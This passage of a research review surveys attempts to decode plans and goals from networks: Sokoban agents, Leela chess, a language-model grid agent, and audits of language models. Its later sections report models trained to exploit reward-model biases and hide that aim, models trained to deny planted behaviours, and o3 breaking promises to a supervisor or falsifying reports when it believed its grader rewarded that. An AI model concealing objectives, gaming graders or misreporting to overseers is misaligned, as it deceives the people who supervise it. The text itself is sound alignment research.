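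When two routes leave the same square, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other, and a small initial advantage soon becomes decisive. In one level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

Researchers disagree about whether the agent searches at all. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the extra time the agent needed did not track the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined. The later paper describes competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. This is much closer to search, though a route's strength only roughly substitutes for an estimate of its value.

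The findings do not depend on a single training run. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of four more networks, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. This suggests that plans may also be readable from new networks of this design. However, the replication covers only how these networks store routes, and all of them trained on the same task.

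### The 40 by 40 board

The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. It can fail on a much larger board even when the solution is simple. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried one level at several sizes, the network solved it at 20 × 20 but not at 40 × 40, where its plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. If every extension passes on 90% of the activation, a chain has about a fifth of its original strength after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the chain no longer fades. When the researchers scaled up the weights that update the memory, the network did solve the 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2. The lower figure looks more reliable, because the appendix also reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations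 became chaotic. Too large a factor would also preserve bad routes, which the network needs to prune.

Nothing in this experiment suggests that scaling the weights gave the agent a new aim. The agent apparently became able to do on a large board what it already did on small ones. If a forecaster had concluded from the faded plan that the far side of the board was safe, that conclusion would have held for the original network but not for the modified one.

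### Where the boxes go and what for

The decoded arrows show where the agent plans to push each box. The usual explanation is that the agent aims to fill all the targets, but the experiments never varied that aim. Many goals can produce the same sequence of actions. In CoinRun's training levels, for instance, a perfectly decoded route to the far right would have fitted an agent seeking the coin just as well as one aiming to move right.

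Bush and colleagues infer that the agent evaluates routes by whether they connect a box to a target. In unfamiliar levels, the agent's plans still linked boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the agent itself was missing from the board. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. These results suggest that the network searches for routes to the targets, and that its arrows reflect more than habits of pushing in certain directions. The loop-free cheese mazes could not provide this evidence.

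However, filling the targets did not conflict with anything else in these levels. The agent's goal could be to fill every target or to put every box on a target, and both goals predict the same plans in every training level. Adding a fifth box without a fifth target could distinguish them. An agent with the first goal would have no use for the spare box, while one with the second might keep rearranging the boxes.

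The agent seems to prefer whichever route connects first in its memory, which is normally the shorter one. A reader could easily infer the wrong goal, "fill the targets by the shortest routes", because the agent usually takes the shortest route and each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started its memory with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each, and the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. A goal set that included a preference for short routes would have predicted the wrong path in the first case.

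Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Their evidence for the reasoning is strong. Their evidence about the goal is that the network starts chains at target squares and favours routes that reach them, which would be expected under several different goals. The 2024 study came closest to decoding something like a goal, using a probe for the next target the agent would fill. The probe's F1 was 54.3%, and editing along its direction worked 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% on the more generous count. Both papers express hope that later research will identify a model's goal.

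### What a set of plans could limit

Decoded plans could still narrow down what the agent is likely to do next on a particular board. Suppose a vase stands on a floor square and breaks if a box passes over it. If the probe labels that square "never", no decoded box route crosses it. In the 2024 study, the box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, so it could give early warning of a route through the vase's square.

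The error rate matters more for a worst-case forecast than these averages suggest. When the layer 2 probe of Bush and colleagues labelled a square "never" for box pushes, it was right 99.4% of the time. But most squares get this label, and if 58 of the 64 do, the probe will wrongly label about one square "never" for every three board positions. The error rate is probably higher for floor squares, where a vase would stand, because the 99.4% also includes walls, which are easy to label correctly.

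A cautious forecaster would therefore consider more than the single most likely plan. The forecast could include every route still active in any layer, even those the network may be about to suppress. It would also have to allow for different orders of pushing the boxes. The agent sometimes leaves a box partway and returns to it later, so four boxes allow more than the 24 orders that would be possible if it always finished one box before starting another. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch.

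In Sokoban, running a copy of the agent on a copy of the board is an easier way to predict its actions than decoding its plans. The prediction would be exact because the game is deterministic and Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes the action it rates highest. Decoded plans would be more useful in environments that can't be simulated as accurately.

Neither method would show what the agent would do if its aim differed from the one people assume. The network forms its plan after it sees the board, so plans collected from ordinary levels don't show what it would plan on a level where two possible aims conflict. A forecaster could read the plan once such a level appeared, which might give enough warning to stop the agent. This is a useful safeguard, but it can't identify safe levels in advance.

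### Plans that change during an episode

Any limit based on a decoded plan also goes out of date. Plans are least reliable at the start of a level, when a single bad push can do the most damage. The agent appears to compensate by walking in a small circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles begin within the first five steps. At the start of a circle, the box probe's F1 averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

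A forecaster could use this by waiting for the plan to settle before trusting it. But pacing is itself a risk if the vase breaks when the agent steps on it. The circles the agent paces are not part of any route from a box to a target, so a forecast based only on box plans would miss them.

Changes to the board can alter the plan as well. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan always changed to go around a newly added wall. When removing a wall opened a better route, the plan changed in three of five examples. Small changes that ought to be irrelevant, such as moving the agent one square, can also switch the network to a different plan.

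This makes it harder to use the decoded routes to decide where to put barriers. Blocking a route that crosses one vase may send the box across another that was not in danger before. A planner would have to read the plan again after adding each barrier, or prepare for every route by which the boxes could still reach the targets. There could be few such routes on a board this small, but preparing only for them relies on the untested assumption that the agent's goal is to move the boxes to the targets.

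## A chess network that computes one move and plays another

The Sokoban agent usually does what its decoded plan shows. In chess, researchers have found thousands of positions where a network appears to compute the winning move but plays another. The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The full engine tries many sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate them. Most of the research is on the policy network alone, which takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move.

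This network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. A move's final probability depends mainly on the activations at the piece's starting and ending squares. The network learned by imitating the results of search, so it gives high probability to moves that a search would examine most. Without any search, it plays far better than most amateurs.

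### Looking ahead to the third move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They used puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

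"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" made a small change to the board in each puzzle that spoiled the right move but barely affected a much weaker network's output. It then patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square at a time. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

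Information about the third move has to reach the first move's target square to affect the choice, and an attention head called L12H12 often carries it there. Zeroing the single number in that head that links the two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations and the square where Leela's first move lands. Its accuracy peaked at 92%. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

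All of these figures come from puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those the weaker network could solve, and kept only those in which Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's correct moves, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

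The researchers had a good reason to leave out the puzzles Leela failed, because they wouldn't have known which line to look for. But in the puzzles they kept, the correct line is also the one Leela plays. The 92% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often a decoded line predicts Leela's move when the two might differ.

### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most kinds of puzzle, and the seventh move's had a small one. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a random network.

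Another of Cruz's experiments, more relevant to worst-case reasoning, used about 600 puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and was confident about how both lines would continue. Disrupting the target square of one first move made Leela more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the third move of one line often had the same effect, which suggests that Leela's choice depends on where both lines lead. A forecaster could treat the two lines as a small set of possibilities and prepare for both.

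The evidence for this is still modest. Each group in Cruz's main comparison contains between 36 and 111 puzzles, and Cruz can't rule out that the network is using sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning. The puzzles also had two likely lines by design, so they don't show how many lines the network represents in an ordinary position.

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 tends to carry information along the best line even when Leela plays a different move. If this pattern holds, the network might compute a solution and fail to use it.

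### The forgotten puzzles

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for cases where a chess network computes one move and plays another. At each layer, they applied the logit lens, which sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and converts the result into move probabilities. They added most of the experiments on discarded solutions in a 2026 revision.

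A puzzle counts as "forgotten" if the right move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. The paper reports 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under similar filters. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the position arises, so it can finish the line if someone else starts it. These counts don't show how often this happens in ordinary play, because the filters keep only difficult puzzles.

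In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move sacrifices a rook. Its probability is 88% at layer 10, 61% at layer 13 and 12% in the output. The output gives 40% and 23% to two safer rook moves, which leave a roughly equal game. This is one of the sharpest reversals, but the shift toward safer moves is typical. The right first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

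Sandmann and colleagues compared the forgotten and solved puzzles in several ways:

| Measurement | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Right move is the top choice at layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Highest probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Average weight on the right move in the training target | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Estimated chance of winning, at the puzzle | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Estimated chance of winning, after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

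In more than half of the forgotten puzzles, the right move had already lost first place by layer 13 (first row), so the last layer is not the only cause.

### Whether the look-ahead still works

To check whether the earlier layers had favoured the right move without looking ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching tests on forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and in 61.6% of puzzles the single link in L12H12 mattered more than the head's other 4,095 numbers combined. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could use for patching.

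It is less certain that look-ahead produced the right move in each case. The researchers tested 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut other strong links in the same heads. These figures are lower bounds on how often the move depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other paths, but simple heuristics may have found some of the moves.

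The probe was less accurate on forgotten puzzles, but the network may not represent those lines any less clearly. Probes on randomly initialized networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

A more practical problem for a forecaster is that the probe requires the square where the first move lands. Sandmann and colleagues took that square from Leela's own move in solved puzzles and from the correct move in forgotten ones. A forecaster who didn't know the solution would have to try every plausible first move and then work out which of the resulting lines the network had computed.

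### What the value head and the training target add

Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move above those after the alternatives. This looks like a contradiction within the network, similar to the mismatch between the actor and critic in CoinRun.

However, the value head's evaluations come from separate runs, after the move has been played. In the puzzle position, it assigns a higher probability on average to a loss than to a win, which is consistent with the poor moves the policy favours. A forecaster reading the value head at that point would not be alerted to the winning move. The 97.0% result still shows that the network can recognize the win one move later.

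The training objective does not explain the mistake either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle to see what it would have taught the network. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training. The network seems to have learned a preference for safe moves that usually works, and to apply it where it doesn't. This resembles goal misgeneralization, although the preference may be closer to a habit than a goal.

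### Steering against safe play

To identify this preference, Sandmann and colleagues used scoring terms from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of another chess engine. The terms measure such things as king safety and the threats each side poses. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how much a term c would change on average if the layer's probabilities π_ℓ chose the move m:

Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

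Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most increases each preference in the final output. Pushing against the direction for concern about the opponent's threats at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the setting. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit solved 519 that Leela had missed and lost 129 that it had solved, raising the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Random directions had much less effect.

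This is good evidence that something like caution suppresses winning moves. Steering as early as layer 2 supports the same explanation. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the right move's log-odds appeared only in the final layer, so the steering seems mainly to have weakened the late suppression.

But with the layer 13 edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the logit lens had not shown the right move as the top choice at any layer. The edit must therefore do more than restore discarded moves. Sharp play tends to solve puzzles, so almost any push towards captures and checks might help. Sandmann and colleagues found that this explains part of the effect, though three of their four safety-related terms worked better than this alone would predict. They don't know how the network implements the preference. They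 found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but tested the causes in only one.

### A correct plan and a wrong forecast

Suppose a forecaster decodes the winning line in the rook puzzle and predicts the sacrifice. The network may have computed that line, but its most likely move is one of the safer rook moves. A worst-case analysis that considered only the decoded line would miss any harm that depended on the safer move. Cruz's results suggest adding a second line, but this would help only if the network's look-ahead also represented the safer move. Sandmann and colleagues traced only the line that starts with the sacrifice.

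Worst-case reasoning over a set of goals can fail here even if the set contains the agent's goal, because the agent may not act in line with that goal. "Win the game" may correctly describe the goal of the network's look-ahead, but it gives no reason to expect a move that gives up a win the network has already found.

The same forecast would usually be right for the full engine. Leela plays the right move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles when it can evaluate up to 2,048 positions before moving, and in none of them when it relies on the network's top choice alone. A set that fits a network may therefore stop fitting when someone adds or removes search.

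### Adding caution to the set

The forecaster could also decode the preference for safe play and add it to the set. A planner could then prepare for both the sacrifice and the safer moves without knowing which preference would prevail. The steering results make this plausible, but the forecaster would need to know considerably more than those results show.

Noticing the preference would be hard without a list of correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues knew the solution to every puzzle, so they could see when the network had discarded it. Without the solutions, the main clue would be disagreement between layers, which is common even when nothing goes wrong. In one puzzle that Leela solves, eight different moves are the top choice at one layer or another. In 23.3% of the solved puzzles, the network changes a wrong top choice at layer 13 to the right move. Play based on layer 13 is about 600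 Elo points weaker than play based on the full network, so late changes are usually improvements.

The forecaster would then have to describe the preference well enough to predict particular moves. "Reduce the opponent's threats" is a human description borrowed from Stockfish, and the network may respond to features that no such term describes. Several moves can be safe in the same position, as in the rook puzzle, and the set would have to include them all. A network that balances safety against attack might also choose a compromise move that neither preference alone would favour, like the agent that stops in the middle of the corridor.

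Two preferences may not be enough. The best steering setting left 28.3% of the forgotten puzzles unsolved. Some of these might need stronger steering, but others could involve a preference that nobody has identified. Limiting the set to "win" and "play safe" would mean attributing every remaining error to one of those two.

A forecaster could avoid naming preferences by listing every move that is the top choice at any layer. This list always includes the network's preferred move, but only because the last layer's choice is the output, which anyone who can run the network on the position can read directly. To set a limit on the network's behavior in positions nobody has tried, the forecaster would need descriptions of the competing preferences, and those descriptions would have to remain accurate there.

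## Language models: a grid-world agent and a planted objective

Leela's preference for safe moves was hard to describe because nobody had chosen it. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by choosing the goal themselves. They can write it into the prompt and try to read it back from the activations, or train it into the model and see whether other people can find it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach the goal square of a grid in as few steps as possible. The grids were drawn in text, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. They ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes without loops. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four directions.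 Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were optimal.

This goal is in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little by itself, as in Craftax. A decoded map of the grid would be more useful if it explained the model's mistakes.

### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Their probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They repeated this for every square to produce a map. A small two-layer network labelled up to 75.7% of squares correctly (on the 11 × 11 grids), compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

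The nonlinear probe found 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labeled several nearby squares as goals. When the researchers kept only the most probable square, it was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest grids. A two-step error can still put the goal on the wrong side of a wall.

Arghal and colleagues infer from the linear probe's failure that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the probe's design could also explain the failure. A linear probe's score for "goal" relative to "open" can only rise or fall steadily as the coordinates change, so the probe can't pick out a single goal square with open floor on both sides, however simply the network stores that square's position. Predicting the distance to the goal doesn't require picking out a square, and on that task the linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one. Before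 the model reasoned, the linear probe explained 42% of the variation in distance and the nonlinear probe explained 40%.

After the model had reasoned, the map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and the goal both became harder to locate. A separate decoder predicted the model's next move more accurately after reasoning (66.5%) than before (41.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings towards selecting an action. The model may still be able to track the goal, since the grid remains in the prompt and later processing can refer back to it. But a forecaster who read the activations just before the model acted would learn more about its next step than about its destination.

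### Mistakes that fit the map

An agent with a wrong map can make a wrong move while still pursuing its goal. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This figure leaves out the moves that were right on the true grid but wrong on the decoded map. Their results imply these shares of all moves:

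| Grid size | Right only on the decoded map | Right only on the true grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 12.8% | 13.1% |

The model's moves fit the decoded map slightly worse than they fit the true grid, at 82.5% compared with 86.9%. If the map were an accurate copy of what guides the model, they should fit it better. Some of the map's errors therefore probably come from the probe, and the 57.9% must include some moves that matched a wrong map by chance.

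Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to keeping only one square each for the agent and the goal, which discards the other probable positions. They also tried keeping the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions. A move apparently counted as right if it was best for at least one combination of these positions. By this measure, the model's moves fitted the decoded positions better than the true grid at every grid size and level of difficulty. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are.

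These top-k sets are the closest anyone has come to decoding a goal set from a language model. But a larger set is easier to agree with by chance. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of an open grid and every candidate goal lies diagonally from it, so that two of the four moves are best for each. A random move has a 50% chance of being best for any one randomly placed candidate. It has an 87.5% chance of being best for at least one of three candidates, 96.9% for five and 99.9% for ten. An agent with no goal, moving at random, would then fit a random set of three about as well as GPT-OSS-20B fits the true grid.

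The actual test is harder than this, because walls often leave only one good move and the probe's candidates cluster around one spot. The top-k result may therefore contain real information. Comparing the decoded sets with random sets of the same size, preferably just as tightly clustered, would show how much, but Arghal and colleagues report no such comparison. They also don't say how often the sets contained the real goal square, which matters more for worst-case reasoning than how many moves the sets can explain.

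### Failed edits and a useless key

Changing one activation could redirect the mouse in the cheese maze, but Arghal and colleagues found no comparable effect in GPT-OSS-20B. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both, and patched activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places in the text where the grids differed.

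Patching all the layers at once did change the move, both at the grid text and just before the answer. However, replacing every layer's activations at the grid text is much like showing the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer is much like copying the other answer. Neither result shows where the model represents its goal, if it does so in any one place.

The map also omits something that attracts the agent. In one variant, the grid contained a useless key and no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves took it towards the key. In another variant, where two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed,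 because it explained at length how keys open doors, even when the grid had no doors.

The probe had no label for keys, so the top-k sets could contain only squares that might hold G. A planner who put a vase on the key's square would have had no warning that the agent might go there. The prompt didn't list the key as a goal either. The researchers found the agent's attraction to the key by placing one in the grid and watching, much as Mini and colleagues found the attraction to the corner.

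### An objective planted by researchers

When researchers train a goal into a model, they know what a decoder should find. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a planted objective. The model first read invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. It then learned to exploit these biases and hide the objective, first by imitating example responses and then through reinforcement learning. In the replication, a final round of training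 made the model better at resisting attempts to extract a confession.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people then investigated the original model, and three found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and an objective had been planted for them to find.

Some methods that only prompted the original model, without examining its internals, also worked. When it was prompted to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases. In the replication, which used a different base model, the same method revealed almost nothing after the final round of training. A method that finds an objective in one model may therefore miss the same objective in another.

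The replication also shows why it matters how decoded goals are described. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model on 46 of the biases and held back five for testing, and the model learned to exploit those five as well. An auditor who listed the film recommendations and each of the other trained habits as separate goals would have failed to predict the new ones. The single goal "do whatever reward models favour" predicts both the trained habits and the new ones.

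Some internal evidence supported that broader description. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that split channels into features in Heist, and found one feature that became active whenever the model exploited any of several unrelated biases. The feature also responded to the invented documents. In the original model, though, it responded mostly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. The researchers don't know whether finding this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

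### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can output only labels that somebody wrote in advance. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder that can answer open questions. In one example, a language model is told to be a pirate and asked what colour the sky is. The decoder, a second copy of the model, receives the first copy's activations and the question "What is the model's goal?", and is trained to answer "To sail the Seven Seas." Its training data included 4,670 goals written in words.

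In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on about a million examples of several kinds and tested them on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task where a model followed a secret encoded instruction, the decoder scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

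These are large improvements for some tasks, but a decoder that misses the secret word four times in five can't support a claim that the secret is among its answers. Karvonen and colleagues also note that their decoders often answer with little basis, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Even a right answer can mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a decoder may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, as a person with the transcript could.

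All these decoders learn from examples where the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. One language model turns an activation h into a written description z, and another turns the description back into an activation, AR(z). Training minimizes the average of

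‖h − AR(z)‖²

so a description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The descriptions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this method on the model in which Marks and colleagues had planted an objective. AI investigators given the descriptions found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than investigators using other tools, and did not need to see its training data. This is the strongest result so far for reading a planted objective in plain language. It shows that the right candidate can emerge without anyone writing a label for it.

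The descriptions are much less reliable for ruling candidates out. A goal could lie in the 20–40% of the variation they don't recover, or at a layer the decoder doesn't read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that for six secret words, activations from an earlier layer revealed the word more reliably than those from the layer used in training. Giving the decoder many layers at once helped.

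Every test improved over the first 100 training steps, but with longer training some got worse, even as the descriptions became better at rebuilding the activations. The descriptions included less about a book's historical period, for example. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction can crowd out details useful to an auditor. If so, a goal could disappear from the descriptions while the official measure of their quality keeps rising.

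The descriptions also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false claims are usually right about the theme and wrong about the details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. But this works only for claims that somebody can check against the text, and claims about the model's goals can't be checked that way.

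*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection. Suppose some descriptions say the model believes it is being tested, and these become rarer when researchers make the prompt more realistic. That would happen whether the activation encodes the belief or only the fact that the prompt looks artificial. A forecaster could make different predictions depending on which reading they choose, as with "go right" and "get the coin".

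*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools that read activations help predict how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. Their descriptions often mentioned both the feature that the researchers were about to change and the behaviour it affected, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped on models with narrowly planted behaviours, so success with planted objectives may overstate how well the tools would work on goals that a model picked up in ordinary training.

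### Ten guesses

*AuditBench* comes close to measuring the coverage of a goal set written in words. It consists of 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours and to deny it when asked. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but nobody else's. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and wrote ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

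With ordinary chat alone, the ten guesses included the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to generate many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%, so the guesses still missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

Tools that read activations sometimes helped greatly. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, activation oracles raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 14 of 16. But on models trained more thoroughly not to confess, such tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average. This suggests that their value depends heavily on how the target was trained.

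A stronger investigator would probably do better, and ten guesses is an arbitrary limit. But more guesses would only partly solve a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues identify, which is that thinking of the right hypothesis is hard even though checking it against the evidence is easy. For example, one model became steadily more excited as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, yet it misinterpreted the behaviour as sycophancy.

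### Whether the list can ever be complete

In the games, the environment limited the possible goals. The largest of Arghal and colleagues' grids has at most 225 squares where a goal could be, and the four objects in Heist have 24 possible orders. Goals expressed in language have no such limit, because any goal can take another condition. "Praise the user's work" and "praise the user's work if the user is from Anthropic" are different goals, and a test with ordinary users would not distinguish a model with the second goal from a model with no such goal. Pan and colleagues' 4,670 goals are useful examples to learn from, but they don't cover all the possibilities.

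Regan and Boutilier's planner could handle infinitely many reward functions because each was a list of numbers within known limits. There is no agreed way to represent goals described in words as numbers, so nobody can identify the extreme members of a set of such goals, or check that a plan that is safe for two goals is also safe for every goal between them.

One could instead sample a thousand descriptions from a decoder and keep them all. This could catch goals that no human had thought of, but the cutoff would be arbitrary. Cohen and Hutter's agent stops adding hypotheses when their combined probability passes a threshold. That total would be hard to trust with a decoder, because a decoder assigns probabilities to sentences rather than goals. Many sentences can describe the same goal, and a vague sentence such as "be helpful" can describe many goals. The total would also be hard to trust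 if the decoder guessed without signalling its uncertainty.

Adding "something else" to the list would make it complete, but a planner could predict nothing from that entry and would have to either ignore it or prepare for anything. Auditors can use a list written in words to warn of particular dangers and can add to it as they find more, but the evidence so far gives no way to tell when it is long enough.

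### Whatever the grader wants

A list of tasks can leave out an important goal, such as reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a well-behaved model do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers intended, so they can be told apart only when the grader's rewards conflict with that intent.

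Højmark and colleagues created the conflict by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. For each version, they trained one copy on invented news articles, memos and other documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could not complete without that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

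| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The goals "finish the task" and "be honest" each predict similar behaviour from both copies. "Do what the leadership wants" predicts a difference in the opposite direction. Only "do what the grader wants" predicts the late version's results, and a list of tasks and values would leave that goal out. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

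They used the same approach for harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is how often a copy uses some style f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − logit R(G opposes f, D prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, whether the other authority was the user, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

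To check the method, they also trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this error to that model's training, since the model they started from already favoured the grader. Even so, using the sign of Δ to remove a candidate from a set could remove the correct one.

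All of this evidence is behavioural. Højmark and colleagues used training to change the model's beliefs and then observed its behaviour, but they didn't decode a goal from its activations. So they can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The two models would act alike under supervision but might act very differently without it.

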